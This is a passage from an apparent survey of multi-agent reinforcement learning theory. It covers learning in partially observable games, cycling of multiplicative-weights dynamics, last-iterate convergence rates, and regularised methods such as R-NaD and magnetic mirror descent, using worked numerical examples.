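Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of tile can fill an n × n grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the task, the environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own cell without knowing the other's cell. The team loses a unit if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if the cells are neighbours and the tiles don't match. To be sure of never losing, both agents must follow the same complete, valid tiling. A single agent who saw both cells could name any two tiles that go together.

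For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment needs only about 40 steps to show the positions one binary digit at a time. However, each agent's policy must specify a tile for each of more than a million cells, and the planner has to search through all possible assignments. Bernstein and colleagues also showed that with three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always determine the state. Better observations can therefore make a game learnable in few episodes even though solving it still takes a very large amount of computation.

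### Observations that reveal enough

Liu and colleagues identified a large class of POMGs that agents can learn without exponentially many episodes. Their condition, called weakly revealing, concerns the emission matrix, which gives the probability of each joint observation (everything all the agents see at one step) in each hidden state. For example, a door may be open or closed, and a sensor may report either. In the matrices below, columns are states and rows are reports.

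$$
\mathbb{O}_{\text{pass}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\mathbb{O}_{\text{fail}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}
$$

The left-hand sensor is correct 80% of the time. The right-hand sensor reports "open" half the time whether or not the door is open, so its reports are useless.

The condition requires that different mixtures of states produce different distributions of observations. Formally, with S hidden states, the S-th singular value of every emission matrix must be at least α, for some α above zero. This singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector, so α measures how well the observations distinguish the mixtures. If one mixture has the door open 10 percentage points more often than another, the left-hand sensor reports "open" 6 points more often, so α is 0.6. For the right-hand sensor and the silent lock, α is zero.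 A sensor that is right 51% of the time meets the condition, but its α is only 0.02.

Mixtures matter because two mixtures of states can produce the same distribution of observations even when each individual state produces a different one. Suppose a sensor always reports correctly when a door is open or closed, but reports "open" half the time when the door is in a third state, ajar. Its reports would then have the same distribution whether the door is always ajar or is open half the time and closed the other half. The one-step condition always fails when there are fewer possible observations than states.

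A single camera frame shows where a ball is, but it takes two to show which way it is moving. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow observations from m consecutive steps to reveal the state, but the number of episodes then grows with A^m. That is manageable for two or three steps. In the silent lock, m would have to cover the whole code, so the number of episodes would again be exponential in the code's length.

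Only the agents' joint observations have to be revealing. If one robot sees the left half of a room and another sees the right half, neither can work out the full state alone, but together they can. Card games with perfect recall also meet this condition, with α equal to 1, if each combination of the players' information sets counts as a state. Many robot teams with noisy cameras plausibly meet it too. A maintenance team would not meet it if a crack in a machine affected no reading until the machine broke.

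### Optimistic maximum likelihood

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) introduced the learning algorithm for single agents. The multi-agent version by Liu and colleagues trains all the players together, using everything they observe. It starts with the set of all models of the right size that satisfy the weakly revealing condition, then repeats the following steps.

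1. For every joint policy without randomisation, it calculates the highest value that any model in the set gives each player.
2. It treats these optimistic values as the payoffs of a large matrix game, in which each action is a complete policy, and computes an equilibrium.
3. The players use that equilibrium for one episode, and the algorithm records all their observations and actions.
4. It keeps only the models that explain the recorded data almost as well as the best one does.

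The last step compares log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities of the data under each model. Suppose an observation occurs 80 times in 100 tries. A model in which its probability is 0.8 has a log-likelihood of about −50.0, compared with −52.6 for a probability of 0.7 and −69.3 for 0.5. If the algorithm keeps models within 5 of the highest log-likelihood, it keeps the model with 0.7 and discards the one with 0.5. This tolerance is wide enough that the true model very probably stays in the set.

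Optimism drives the exploration. As long as the true model is in the set, the calculated values are never too low. If they are about right, the players are already close to equilibrium. If they are much too high, the algorithm discards the models that produced them, because the episodes contradict those models. In the silent lock, each failure rules out only one sequence, so optimism doesn't help. The weakly revealing condition ensures that the data reveal wrong models much sooner.

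Liu and colleagues proved that after k episodes, the total amount by which the players fell short of equilibrium is at most about

$$\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{k\,(S^2A+SO)}$$

times a power of the episode length H and some logarithms, where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations. For each episode, this total counts the most that any one player could have gained by deviating. Bringing the average down to ε therefore takes about

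$$\frac{S^4A^2O^2(S^2A+SO)}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, again leaving out H and the logarithms. With two states, four joint actions, four joint observations, α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, that is about 76 million episodes. If α were 0.02, the figure would be 810,000 times higher. The bound is polynomial in the length of the game, but a barely informative sensor can still make it enormous.

The bound also scales poorly with the number of agents, because A and O are products over all agents. If each agent has two actions and two observations, the numerator is about 98,000 with two agents and about 10^17 with ten. Liu and colleagues note that methods designed for tree games avoid this problem because their bounds depend on the sum of the players' infoset counts.

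The algorithm is also impractical to run. Over five steps with two possible observations per step, a player can see 62 different observation sequences, including partial ones. With two actions, the player therefore has 2^62 deterministic policies, and the matrix game needs a row for each. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information, but it doesn't give a practical way to use it.

### Opponents whose view stays hidden

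In self-play, the algorithm can use every player's observations. A learner facing an outside opponent has only its own, and Liu and colleagues proved that learning can then again require exponentially many samples. This can happen even when the opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows and the learner can always see the state.

The game starts in an upper or a lower corridor with equal probability. At each step, the learner enters one of two rooms, one lit and one dark, without knowing which is which. If the learner enters a lit room, the opponent sees which corridor the learner is in. At the end, the opponent guesses the corridor, and the learner earns a reward of 1 if the guess is wrong. An opponent who has seen nothing always guesses "upper", so the learner can win only in the lower corridor, and only by choosing the dark room every time. With 19 pairs of rooms, only one of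 the 2^19 = 524,288 routes can win, and the learner cannot tell from a loss which rooms were lit.

A replay that shows the opponent's observations solves the problem. After one episode in the lower corridor, the learner can check which of the rooms it entered were lit. Since each pair contains one lit room and one dark room, it can then infer the entire dark route.

For the general case, Liu and colleagues adapted their algorithm to use such replays. The learner keeps a set of plausible models as before, and picks the model and policy with the highest guaranteed payoff against the worst possible opponents. If the game is weakly revealing, the learner's regret compared with the payoff it could guarantee in the true game grows only in proportion to √k. Ordinary regret uses a stronger benchmark, which can take exponentially many episodes to match even when nothing is hidden.

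Replays are not enough if the state becomes clear only over two or more steps, because the opponent may be able to keep it hidden. In another of their examples, one of the opponent's actions would reveal the hidden state at the next step, but an opponent who never takes it turns the game into a silent lock.

Liu and colleagues name Dota, StarCraft and poker as games in which players can usually watch replays from every side. This fits the video games well, but a poker replay would have to show folded cards, which players at an ordinary table keep hidden.

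### Sharing information during play

To reduce computing time as well as episodes, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, let the agents tell each other part of what they see. They also require the joint observations to be γ-observable, a condition closely related to weak revealing:

$$\|\mathbb{O}b-\mathbb{O}b'\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1$$

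Here b and b′ are any two beliefs (probability distributions over the hidden states), and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. One example is a sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and otherwise picks a state at random. For the door, γ = 0.6 gives the sensor that is right 80% of the time.

Liu and Zhang proved that both conditions are necessary in general. With only one of them, computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in zero-sum games and in teams.

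Their method separates common information, which every agent has, from each agent's private information. For each possible value of the common information, it chooses a rule for each agent to turn its private information into an action. This produces a game in which nothing is hidden, because the common information serves as the state. The algorithm solves this game backwards from the last step. The common information grows with every step, so the algorithm keeps only the most recent part. This is safe under γ-observability, because new observations soon make old ones unnecessary.

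The method needs an arrangement in which beliefs based on the common information do not depend on the policies that the agents have been using. Liu and Zhang list several that qualify:

- All agents share everything with a delay of one step, an arrangement that suits power control.
- One agent controls the state and shares its observations immediately, while the other's arrive late. Similar delays occur in network routing, where packets reach different hosts at different times.
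- All agents share everything immediately.

Cars from the same company that exchange road reports could plausibly meet the sharing requirement. Rivals in a card game have no reason to.

In these arrangements, both the number of episodes and the computing time are at most about

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}}$$

where C is a constant. Growth of this kind is called quasi-polynomial. Doubling the length of the game adds a fixed amount to the exponent, whereas in the silent lock it doubles the exponent. The bound is still astronomical for small games. With C set to 1, two states, four joint actions, four joint observations, 20 steps, γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 10^73 episodes.

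For teams, this guarantee covers only equilibria. Finding the best joint policy requires choosing all the agents' rules together at every step, and Liu and Zhang showed that making even one such choice is NP-hard with two agents. The choice becomes manageable under further restrictions, for example if only one agent at a time can affect the state, or if the agents form a chain in which each knows everything the previous one knows.

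Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general account of who knows what. They draw a decision problem as a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it directly affects. They then look for the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that separates past observations from future ones, meaning that once these variables are fixed, the past doesn't further help predict the future. Their bound on the number of episodes depends on how many values this set can take. For example, if a system has 20 hidden switches but only one affects anything later, the set has two possible values instead of about a million.

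In a standard POMG, the separating set is the hidden state, so the account agrees with earlier results. A small separating set does not guarantee efficient learning, since the silent lock needs only one hidden variable with two values. Altabaa and Yang therefore restrict their guarantee to problems in which small estimation errors do not grow too large, which excludes problems with observations as uninformative as the lock's. Their algorithm also relies on calculations that are intractable in general, as Liu and Zhang point out.

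### Seeing the hidden state during training

In the lock example, centralised training with access to the hidden state helps as much as adding the clicks. The agent finds the code within 21 attempts and can then open the lock even when it doesn't click.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results on hindsight observation, in which the learner sees the states only after each episode. A polynomial number of episodes is then enough for learning, without any condition on the observations. But the learner must still plan how to act without seeing the state, and this planning remains PSPACE-hard.

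Cai and colleagues studied two methods that engineers already use with simulators. One is expert distillation, in which a teacher that sees the full state learns to act, and a student then learns to imitate it from observations alone. Learning is much easier when the state is visible, but the teacher never has to deal with uncertainty about it, so its behaviour can be a poor model for the student.

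Suppose two states are equally likely and only the teacher can tell them apart. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.1, but only in state 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 1, but only in state 2. The teacher always picks the rewarded action, so it uses each one half the time. A student that copies these proportions averages a reward of 0.275, while always choosing action 2 would average 0.5. Cai and colleagues proved that distillation can fail in this way even with unlimited data and partly informative observations.

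Distillation works if an agent's history always determines the current state. The lock meets this condition, because an agent that knows the code and remembers its own presses can tell whether it has made a mistake. The student then needs only the teacher's policy and a decoder, which works out the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial. In a game with several agents, each agent must decode the state from its own information, including whatever the others share. If they can decode it only by pooling all their information, computing even a coarse correlated equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard.

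The other method, asymmetric actor-critic, gives the state to the critic and only the history to the policy. It usually updates the policy only for histories that came up in play. Cai and colleagues showed that this can take more than polynomially many episodes, under standard assumptions about computational hardness. Their version first uses the visible states to learn how the state changes and what the sensors report, then calculates how likely each state is after any short sequence of recent actions and observations. It can then average the critic's estimates over the possible states and update the policy for every sequence, including those that never came up.

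They extended this approach to games with Liu and Zhang's sharing arrangements. Given a good enough estimate of these probabilities, reaching an approximate equilibrium takes about H⁴SAO/ε² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. For the 20-step game above, that is about 500 million with the constant set to 1, compared with 10^73 when the states are hidden during training. Estimating the probabilities takes a polynomial number of additional episodes. Computing time is still quasi-polynomial.

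Natural cases include robots that learn to walk in simulation, and driving systems and laboratory robots with extra sensors. The theory assumes that the training system reports the state exactly, and Cai and colleagues leave biased or delayed reports as an open problem. They tested their methods only on small, randomly generated single-agent problems. In one ten-step problem, distillation achieved an average reward of 7.26, compared with 6.41 for the usual asymmetric actor-critic.

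### Agents that affect only each other's rewards

The bounds for general POMGs grow exponentially with the number of agents because every agent's actions can affect everything that happens next. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) removes this exponential growth for games with decoupled dynamics. In these games, each agent has its own hidden state, which changes only with its own actions, and the agents affect each other only through their rewards.

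One example is a wireless network. Each device has a queue of data whose length depends on its own transmissions, but devices that transmit at high power at once interfere with each other. In an energy market, each household controls its own battery, but the price depends on what everyone does. Robots that must avoid each other also fit, as long as collisions only reduce the reward. Two robots carrying the same table don't fit, because each one moves the other.

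The rewards must also have a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its state or action. Teams with a common reward satisfy this automatically.

The last main requirement is filter stability, which means old information quickly loses its value. Each new action and observation must multiply the distance between any two beliefs by at most 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5, ten steps reduce the distance to about a thousandth, so a policy can safely ignore anything older. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that this requires observations to be noisy enough and states to change randomly enough. Weak revealing, by contrast, requires informative observations.

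The agents learn without communicating. In each round, they play a batch of episodes with their current policies plus some random actions. Each agent estimates how its recent history changes and what rewards follow, calculates the best action after each short history, and moves its policy partway towards that action. If the learning process visits the important histories often enough, then with high probability one of the policies from the run is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The required number of episodes is quasi-polynomial overall and not exponential in the number of agents.

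That number can still be very large. With two actions, three-step histories, ε = 0.1 and a probability of at least 0.2 for every observation, just the factors that depend on these values multiply to about 4 × 10^14 episodes per round. The requirement about visiting important histories is also hard to check in advance, because it depends on the policies the agents use as they learn. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which kinds of games satisfy it.

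## Why do agents that learn together circle or slow down?

Learning together can be slow even in a game with one decision and no hidden state, because each agent keeps changing what the others have to learn. To any one learner, the other agents are part of the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent starts to play paper more often, rock loses more often, as if the rules had changed.

In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) call this problem non-stationarity. The rewards and events an agent can expect from its actions shift whenever another agent updates its policy, but most single-agent methods assume they stay fixed. Huh and Mohapatra add that these shifts come from the other agents' learning, which often responds to what the first agent has just done, so they are not random noise.

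### Going round in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. At equilibrium, both play each action a third of the time. They learn by multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret method also called Hedge. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηu), where u is the action's average payoff against the opponent's current policy and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

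Both players start with probabilities of 0.5 for rock and 0.25 each for paper and scissors, and η is 1. Against this mix, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors loses 0.25. The players multiply the three probabilities by 1, 1.28 and 0.78, then rescale them to get 0.49 for rock, 0.32 for paper and 0.19 for scissors. Paper now earns 0.30, so its probability rises again in the next round. Both players always have the same policy, and the table shows it through 13 rounds.

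| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Paper overtakes rock, scissors overtakes paper, and by round 13 rock leads again, with a higher probability than at the start. Paper won an average of 0.20 per round in the first five rounds but lost an average of 0.58 per round in rounds 8 to 10, so old experience is misleading. This is a problem for methods that train repeatedly on stored episodes.

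Papoudakis and colleagues describe several remedies. One weights each stored episode according to how likely it would be under the current policies. Another uses a centralised critic that takes everyone's actions as input. In rock-paper-scissors, paper always loses to scissors, so a critic given both players' actions has a fixed target. In a longer game, the value of what comes next still depends on everyone's policies, so even this critic's target changes as those policies change.

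The average policy in the last row is much harder to exploit than the policies the players actually used, against which a best response would have won 0.40 per round on average. Under multiplicative weights, a policy depends only on its starting point and each action's total payoff so far. When the policy returns to an earlier point, the differences between those totals must also be back to their earlier values, so every action's total payoff since then is the same. In rock-paper-scissors, this is possible only if the opponent's average policy over the lap was the equilibrium. With η = 1, the policy overshoots its starting point, and the average is only roughly the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 110 rounds, the probability of rock returns to about 0.53, and the average is within one percentage point of a third for every action.

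Smaller steps do not stop the circling. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied FTRL methods, which include multiplicative weights, in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost any starting point. Average regret still falls as 1/t, so low regret is not evidence that the policies have settled.

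The path spirals outwards when the steps are of ordinary size. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves that in rock-paper-scissors, multiplicative weights moves ever further from equilibrium for any sequence of positive step sizes, unless it starts exactly there. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes the same drift in other zero-sum games, towards policies that give some actions almost no probability. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play concentrates on deterministic policies when the players learn from randomly sampled actions. In rock-paper-scissors, these policies are the easiest to exploit.

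### Why not simply use the average?

For a small game, a program can store the average policy in a table. But averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their policies. Suppose a network has two weights, v and w, and bets with probability 1/(1 + exp(−vw)). It bets 98% of the time whether both weights are 2 or both are −2. Averaging those two sets of weights gives zeros, and a network with zero weights bets half the time rather than 98%.

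*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes two ways around this problem. A program can save many snapshots of the network and pick one at random. Using the same snapshot for a whole episode gives the correct average over sequences of actions, but a thousand snapshots of a network with 100 million weights take up about 400 gigabytes. Alternatively, the program can train a second network to imitate the average, but that network adds its own errors.

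Researchers have therefore looked for methods with last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches equilibrium. Such convergence also matters when play during training has real consequences, for example if two firms learn to set prices by selling to actual customers.

### A good opponent teaches less

Guaranteeing last-iterate convergence slows learning when each player sees only its own payoffs. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Harder Path* with a game in which each player has two actions. Each entry below is the probability that the column player wins.

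| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose ε is either 0.01 or −0.01. The column player should choose left half the time in both cases. The row player should choose top about 51.5% of the time if ε is 0.01 and about 48.5% if ε is −0.01, so the row player has to find out which game it is in.

If the column player chooses left with probability 1/2 + δ, a row player who chooses top loses with probability

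$$\frac12+\frac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\varepsilon$$

This probability differs between the two possible games by 4δ × 0.01. If the column player always chooses left, δ is 0.5 and the difference is 0.02, which takes about 2,500 trials to detect. If δ is 0.01, the difference is 0.0004, which takes about 6 million trials. At δ = 0, the column player's equilibrium policy, both of the row player's actions lose exactly half the time in either game, so the row player learns nothing about which game it is playing.

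The rate follows from adding up this evidence. Each round contributes an amount proportional to (δε)², and the row player can identify the game once the total reaches about 1. If δ can stay at 0.5, the total after T rounds is proportional to Tε², so the smallest detectable ε shrinks as T^(-1/2). But if the column player's policy must also converge, δ has to shrink over time. If it shrinks as t^(-1/4), the squares of δ add up to about 2√T, so the total evidence is proportional to ε²√T and the smallest detectable ε shrinks as T^(-1/4), which matches the assumed rate. If δ shrank faster, as t^(-1/3), the evidence would grow only as ε²T^(1/3), and the smallest detectable ε would shrink no faster than T^(-1/6).

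Ignoring constants, bringing NashConv down to 0.01 therefore takes 10⁴ rounds if only the average policy has to be good, but 10⁸ if the policies in use do. The 10⁸ figure is for the root-mean-square gap, which gives heavy weight to occasional large deviations. For the plain average gap, Fiegel and colleagues' bound is T^(-1/3), or 10⁶ rounds, because the column player can then play far from equilibrium in a small share of rounds without raising the average much.

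The theorem assumes that the players do not communicate and that the row player never sees the column player's moves. If the row player does see them, it can single out the rounds in which it played top and the column player played left. The column player wins about 65.7% of these rounds in one game and 67.7% in the other, however often it chooses left. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses the opponent's actions to reach a rate of T^(-1/2) with high probability. It also reports that, without them, the best possible rate with high probability is T^(-1/4).

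The slower rate matters for separate learners, such as rival firms' bidding programs that receive only their own results. It is not a barrier in self-play on a simulator, because the training program can usually record both players' moves.

### Algorithms for the last iterate

Fiegel and colleagues give two algorithms that reach the T^(-1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors. In one, both players usually play their current average policies but occasionally switch together to an ordinary low-regret bandit algorithm. They switch in round t with probability t^(-1/2), so they learn in only about 20,000 of 100 million rounds. In the rest, they play good policies but learn nothing. The players need a shared random seed to coordinate the switches, and they still have to compute averages. Fiegel and colleagues say that the rounds spent on the average policies have no practical use beyond meeting the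 guarantee.

Their other algorithm needs no average. Each player pulls its policy towards uniform play with strength α. After T rounds, the players are within about 1/(α√T) of the equilibrium of this modified game, and that equilibrium is off by about α in the original game. The two errors balance when α is T^(-1/4). With the constants included and two actions per player, the guaranteed error reaches 0.01 after about 250 billion rounds.

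This second algorithm also requires the players to fix T in advance, and its full guarantee applies only at the end. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) that such guarantees are easy to obtain, because players could use any low-regret method for T − 1 rounds and then play the average in round T. Fiegel and colleagues have a version that covers every round, but it again needs a shared seed.

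Cai and colleagues instead turn averages into last iterates directly. Each player runs a low-regret algorithm internally but plays the running average of its policies. The internal algorithm needs to know what each action would have earned against the opponent's internal policy, which nobody played. In games where payoffs are linear in each player's policy, including all two-player matrix games, the player can calculate this as

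$$u^t=t\,\bar u^{\,t}-(t-1)\,\bar u^{\,t-1}$$

where ū is the payoff of each action against the opponent's running average. If paper earns 0.06 against the average after three rounds and 0.10 after four, it would have earned 4 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.22 against the opponent's fourth internal policy.

If the internal algorithm counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next ones, the gap shrinks as (log d)/T, where d is the number of actions. For this, each player must see what every action would have earned on average. With bandit feedback, the players must instead estimate those payoffs by keeping their policies nearly fixed for a long phase. Multiplying by t also multiplies the estimation errors, so the phases have to grow as t⁴. After t phases, the gap is about 1/t, but about t⁵ rounds have passed, so the gap shrinks as T^(-1/5).

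Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(-1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, extended the method to players who choose from continuous ranges, such as prices or quantities of a resource. They reach a rate of T^(-1/4) with high probability, but their players observe more than in ordinary bandit feedback. Each player sees the exact value of the two chosen strategies, whereas a player in a matrix game sees the result of one randomly drawn pair of actions. In poker, a player with this richer feedback would learn a policy's average winnings against the opponent's current policy, not the result of a single hand. The player can then shift its strategy very slightly, see how the value changes, and scale up the difference. If it saw only single hands, luck would hide such a small change. Maiti and colleagues say that results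 for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

| What each player observes | Policy that must be good | Gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of every action | In use | 1/T | 100 |
| Own payoff only | Average | T^(-1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | In use | T^(-1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Own payoff only, best possible | In use | T^(-1/4) | 10⁸ |
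| Own payoff only, Cai and colleagues' method | In use | T^(-1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Exact value of both strategies | In use | T^(-1/4) | 10⁸ |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions. Except for the last row, these rates are for matrix games. Fiegel and colleagues expect both of their methods to extend to game trees with the same dependence on T, but leave open how the rates should depend on the size of the tree.

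### Regularised Nash Dynamics

The practical response to circling is regularisation, which changes the payoffs so that learning heads towards a single point. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) shows that FTRL also cycles in games with hidden information. It then develops the theory behind a method now called Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which repeats three steps.

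The first step penalises each player for departing from a reference policy. In a game with one decision each, player i's new reward is

$$\tilde r_i=r_i-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{j}(a_{j})}{\pi_{j}^{\text{ref}}(a_{j})}$$

where j is the opponent and α is the strength of the penalty. A player pays for choosing an action that it now plays more often than the reference does. The opponent receives the payment, which keeps the game zero-sum.

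Next, the players learn in the modified game, using a continuous-time form of multiplicative weights:

$$\frac{d\pi_i(a)}{dt}=\pi_i(a)\Big[Q_i(a)-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\,Q_i(b)\Big]$$

Here Q is an action's average payoff including the penalties, so actions that do better than the player's average become more likely. The policies stop changing when all actions earn the same modified payoff, which happens when

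$$\pi_i(a)\ \propto\ \pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(q_i(a)/\alpha\big)$$

where q is the action's payoff in the original game. In the last step, this fixed point becomes the new reference policy, and the process starts again.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues set α to 0.2 and start from reference policies that choose heads 99.9% of the time. The table gives their first fixed point, followed by three more calculated from the formula above.

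| Reference policies reset | Player 1 heads | Player 2 heads | NashConv in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| Once | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| Twice | 0.472 | 0.387 | 0.28 |
| Three times | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.05 |
| Four times | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

The penalty biases each fixed point towards its reference, and the bias disappears only because the reference keeps moving. A larger α makes the policies settle faster within each stage, but also keeps them closer to the old reference, so more stages are needed.

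Perolat and colleagues proved both parts of this for game trees, in continuous time and with exact payoffs. Within a stage, the distance to the fixed point shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt). This version divides the penalty at each infoset by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow play to reach it, which is hard to estimate from samples. A version for zero-sum games avoids the division, but its guaranteed rate is multiplied by the lowest such probability for any infoset. If chance and the opponent's moves lead to some infoset only once in a thousand episodes, the guaranteed rate is at least a thousand times slower.

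They also proved that the sequence of fixed points converges to a Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. They conjectured that the result holds more generally. Kuhn poker does not meet the condition, because a player at equilibrium never calls a bet with the Jack. Most card games also contain actions that a good player never takes.

DeepNash, the program that reached human expert level at Stratego with this method, replaces the exact calculations with a neural network and sampled games. It runs each stage for a fixed number of updates and moves smoothly from one reference to the next, so it only approximates each fixed point. Its network gives every legal action at least a small probability, so it occasionally blunders. Perolat and colleagues therefore set very low probabilities to zero late in training and again during play.

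### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, combined the pull and the learning step in a single update called magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big\}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one policy is from another. The first term favours actions with high payoffs. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, and the third limits how far one update can move. The solution has a simple form:

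$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

With α = 0, this update is the multiplicative weights rule that spiralled outwards in rock-paper-scissors, so limiting the size of each step, as PPO does, is not enough to stop the circling. With a uniform magnet and α = η = 1, the same starting policy of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 moves to 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31 after three updates.

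Sokota and colleagues proved that the policies in use converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game if η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's payoffs react to changes in the other's policy. Each update then multiplies the upper bound on the distance to that equilibrium by 1/(1 + ηα). In rock-paper-scissors L is 1, so η can be as large as α. With η = α, reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 460 updates when the pull is α = 0.1 and about 46,000 when it is α = 0.01.

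A stronger pull toward the magnet adds more bias. The bias doesn't appear in rock-paper-scissors because the uniform magnet is already the equilibrium. In general, the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose bad ones. In Kuhn poker, for example, calling a bet with the Jack always loses one unit more than folding. If the update applies separately at each infoset with a uniform magnet, a player at the fixed point still calls with the Jack 0.7% of the time when α is 0.2 and 12% when α is 0.5.

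The proof covers matrix games and game trees, but only with exact payoffs for every action. For trees, the update must also work on the probabilities of whole action sequences. The version that suits neural networks updates each infoset separately and has no such guarantee, although it converged in Sokota and colleagues' tests on small games. To remove the bias, they either weakened the pull toward the magnet over time or moved the magnet slowly toward the current policy, much as R-NaD resets its reference. Both variants approached a Nash equilibrium in experiments, but neither comes with a proof.

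R-NaD's guarantees for game trees assume continuous time. Magnetic mirror descent's guarantees cover discrete updates with a finite step size, but not the form of the method used in deep learning. Neither analysis accounts for errors from estimating payoffs through play.

### Policy gradients with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues closed part of this gap with QFR (Q-function based regret minimisation), which they describe as the first policy-gradient method with proven convergence of this kind in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. QFR learns from one sampled episode at a time. It adds a penalty of strength α at each infoset and keeps every action's probability above a small minimum so that the players keep reaching every infoset.

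It guarantees that at least one of the T policies in the run, the best iterate, is close to the regularised equilibrium. The divergence between the two is at most of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the distance between them is at most of order T^(-1/4). To find that policy, the program must regularly calculate the exploitability of its current policies, which is practical only in games small enough to compute a best response. The penalty also leaves an exploitability of order α in the original game, so the designer has to keep α small or reduce it gradually.

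The theorem also requires players to learn more slowly at early decisions than at later ones. Changing the opening moves changes how often play reaches each later decision, and the later decisions need time to adjust before the opening changes again. In experiments on four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate everywhere and the method still worked. The proof also assumes that the probabilities at each infoset can be updated separately, but a neural network shares its weights across infosets, so an update meant for one decision changes the policy at many others.

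## Why are the lessons from sampled games so noisy?

Methods that provably reach equilibrium often use the exact average payoff of every action. An agent that learns by playing has to estimate those payoffs from episodes whose results also depend on the cards, the opponent's choices and the agent's own later choices. Variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean, measures this noise. If the variance is a hundred times larger, the agent must average a hundred times as many episodes to get an equally precise estimate.

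### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids the noise by working through the whole game tree. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich et al., 2007) showed that a player can minimise overall regret by minimising regret separately at each infoset.

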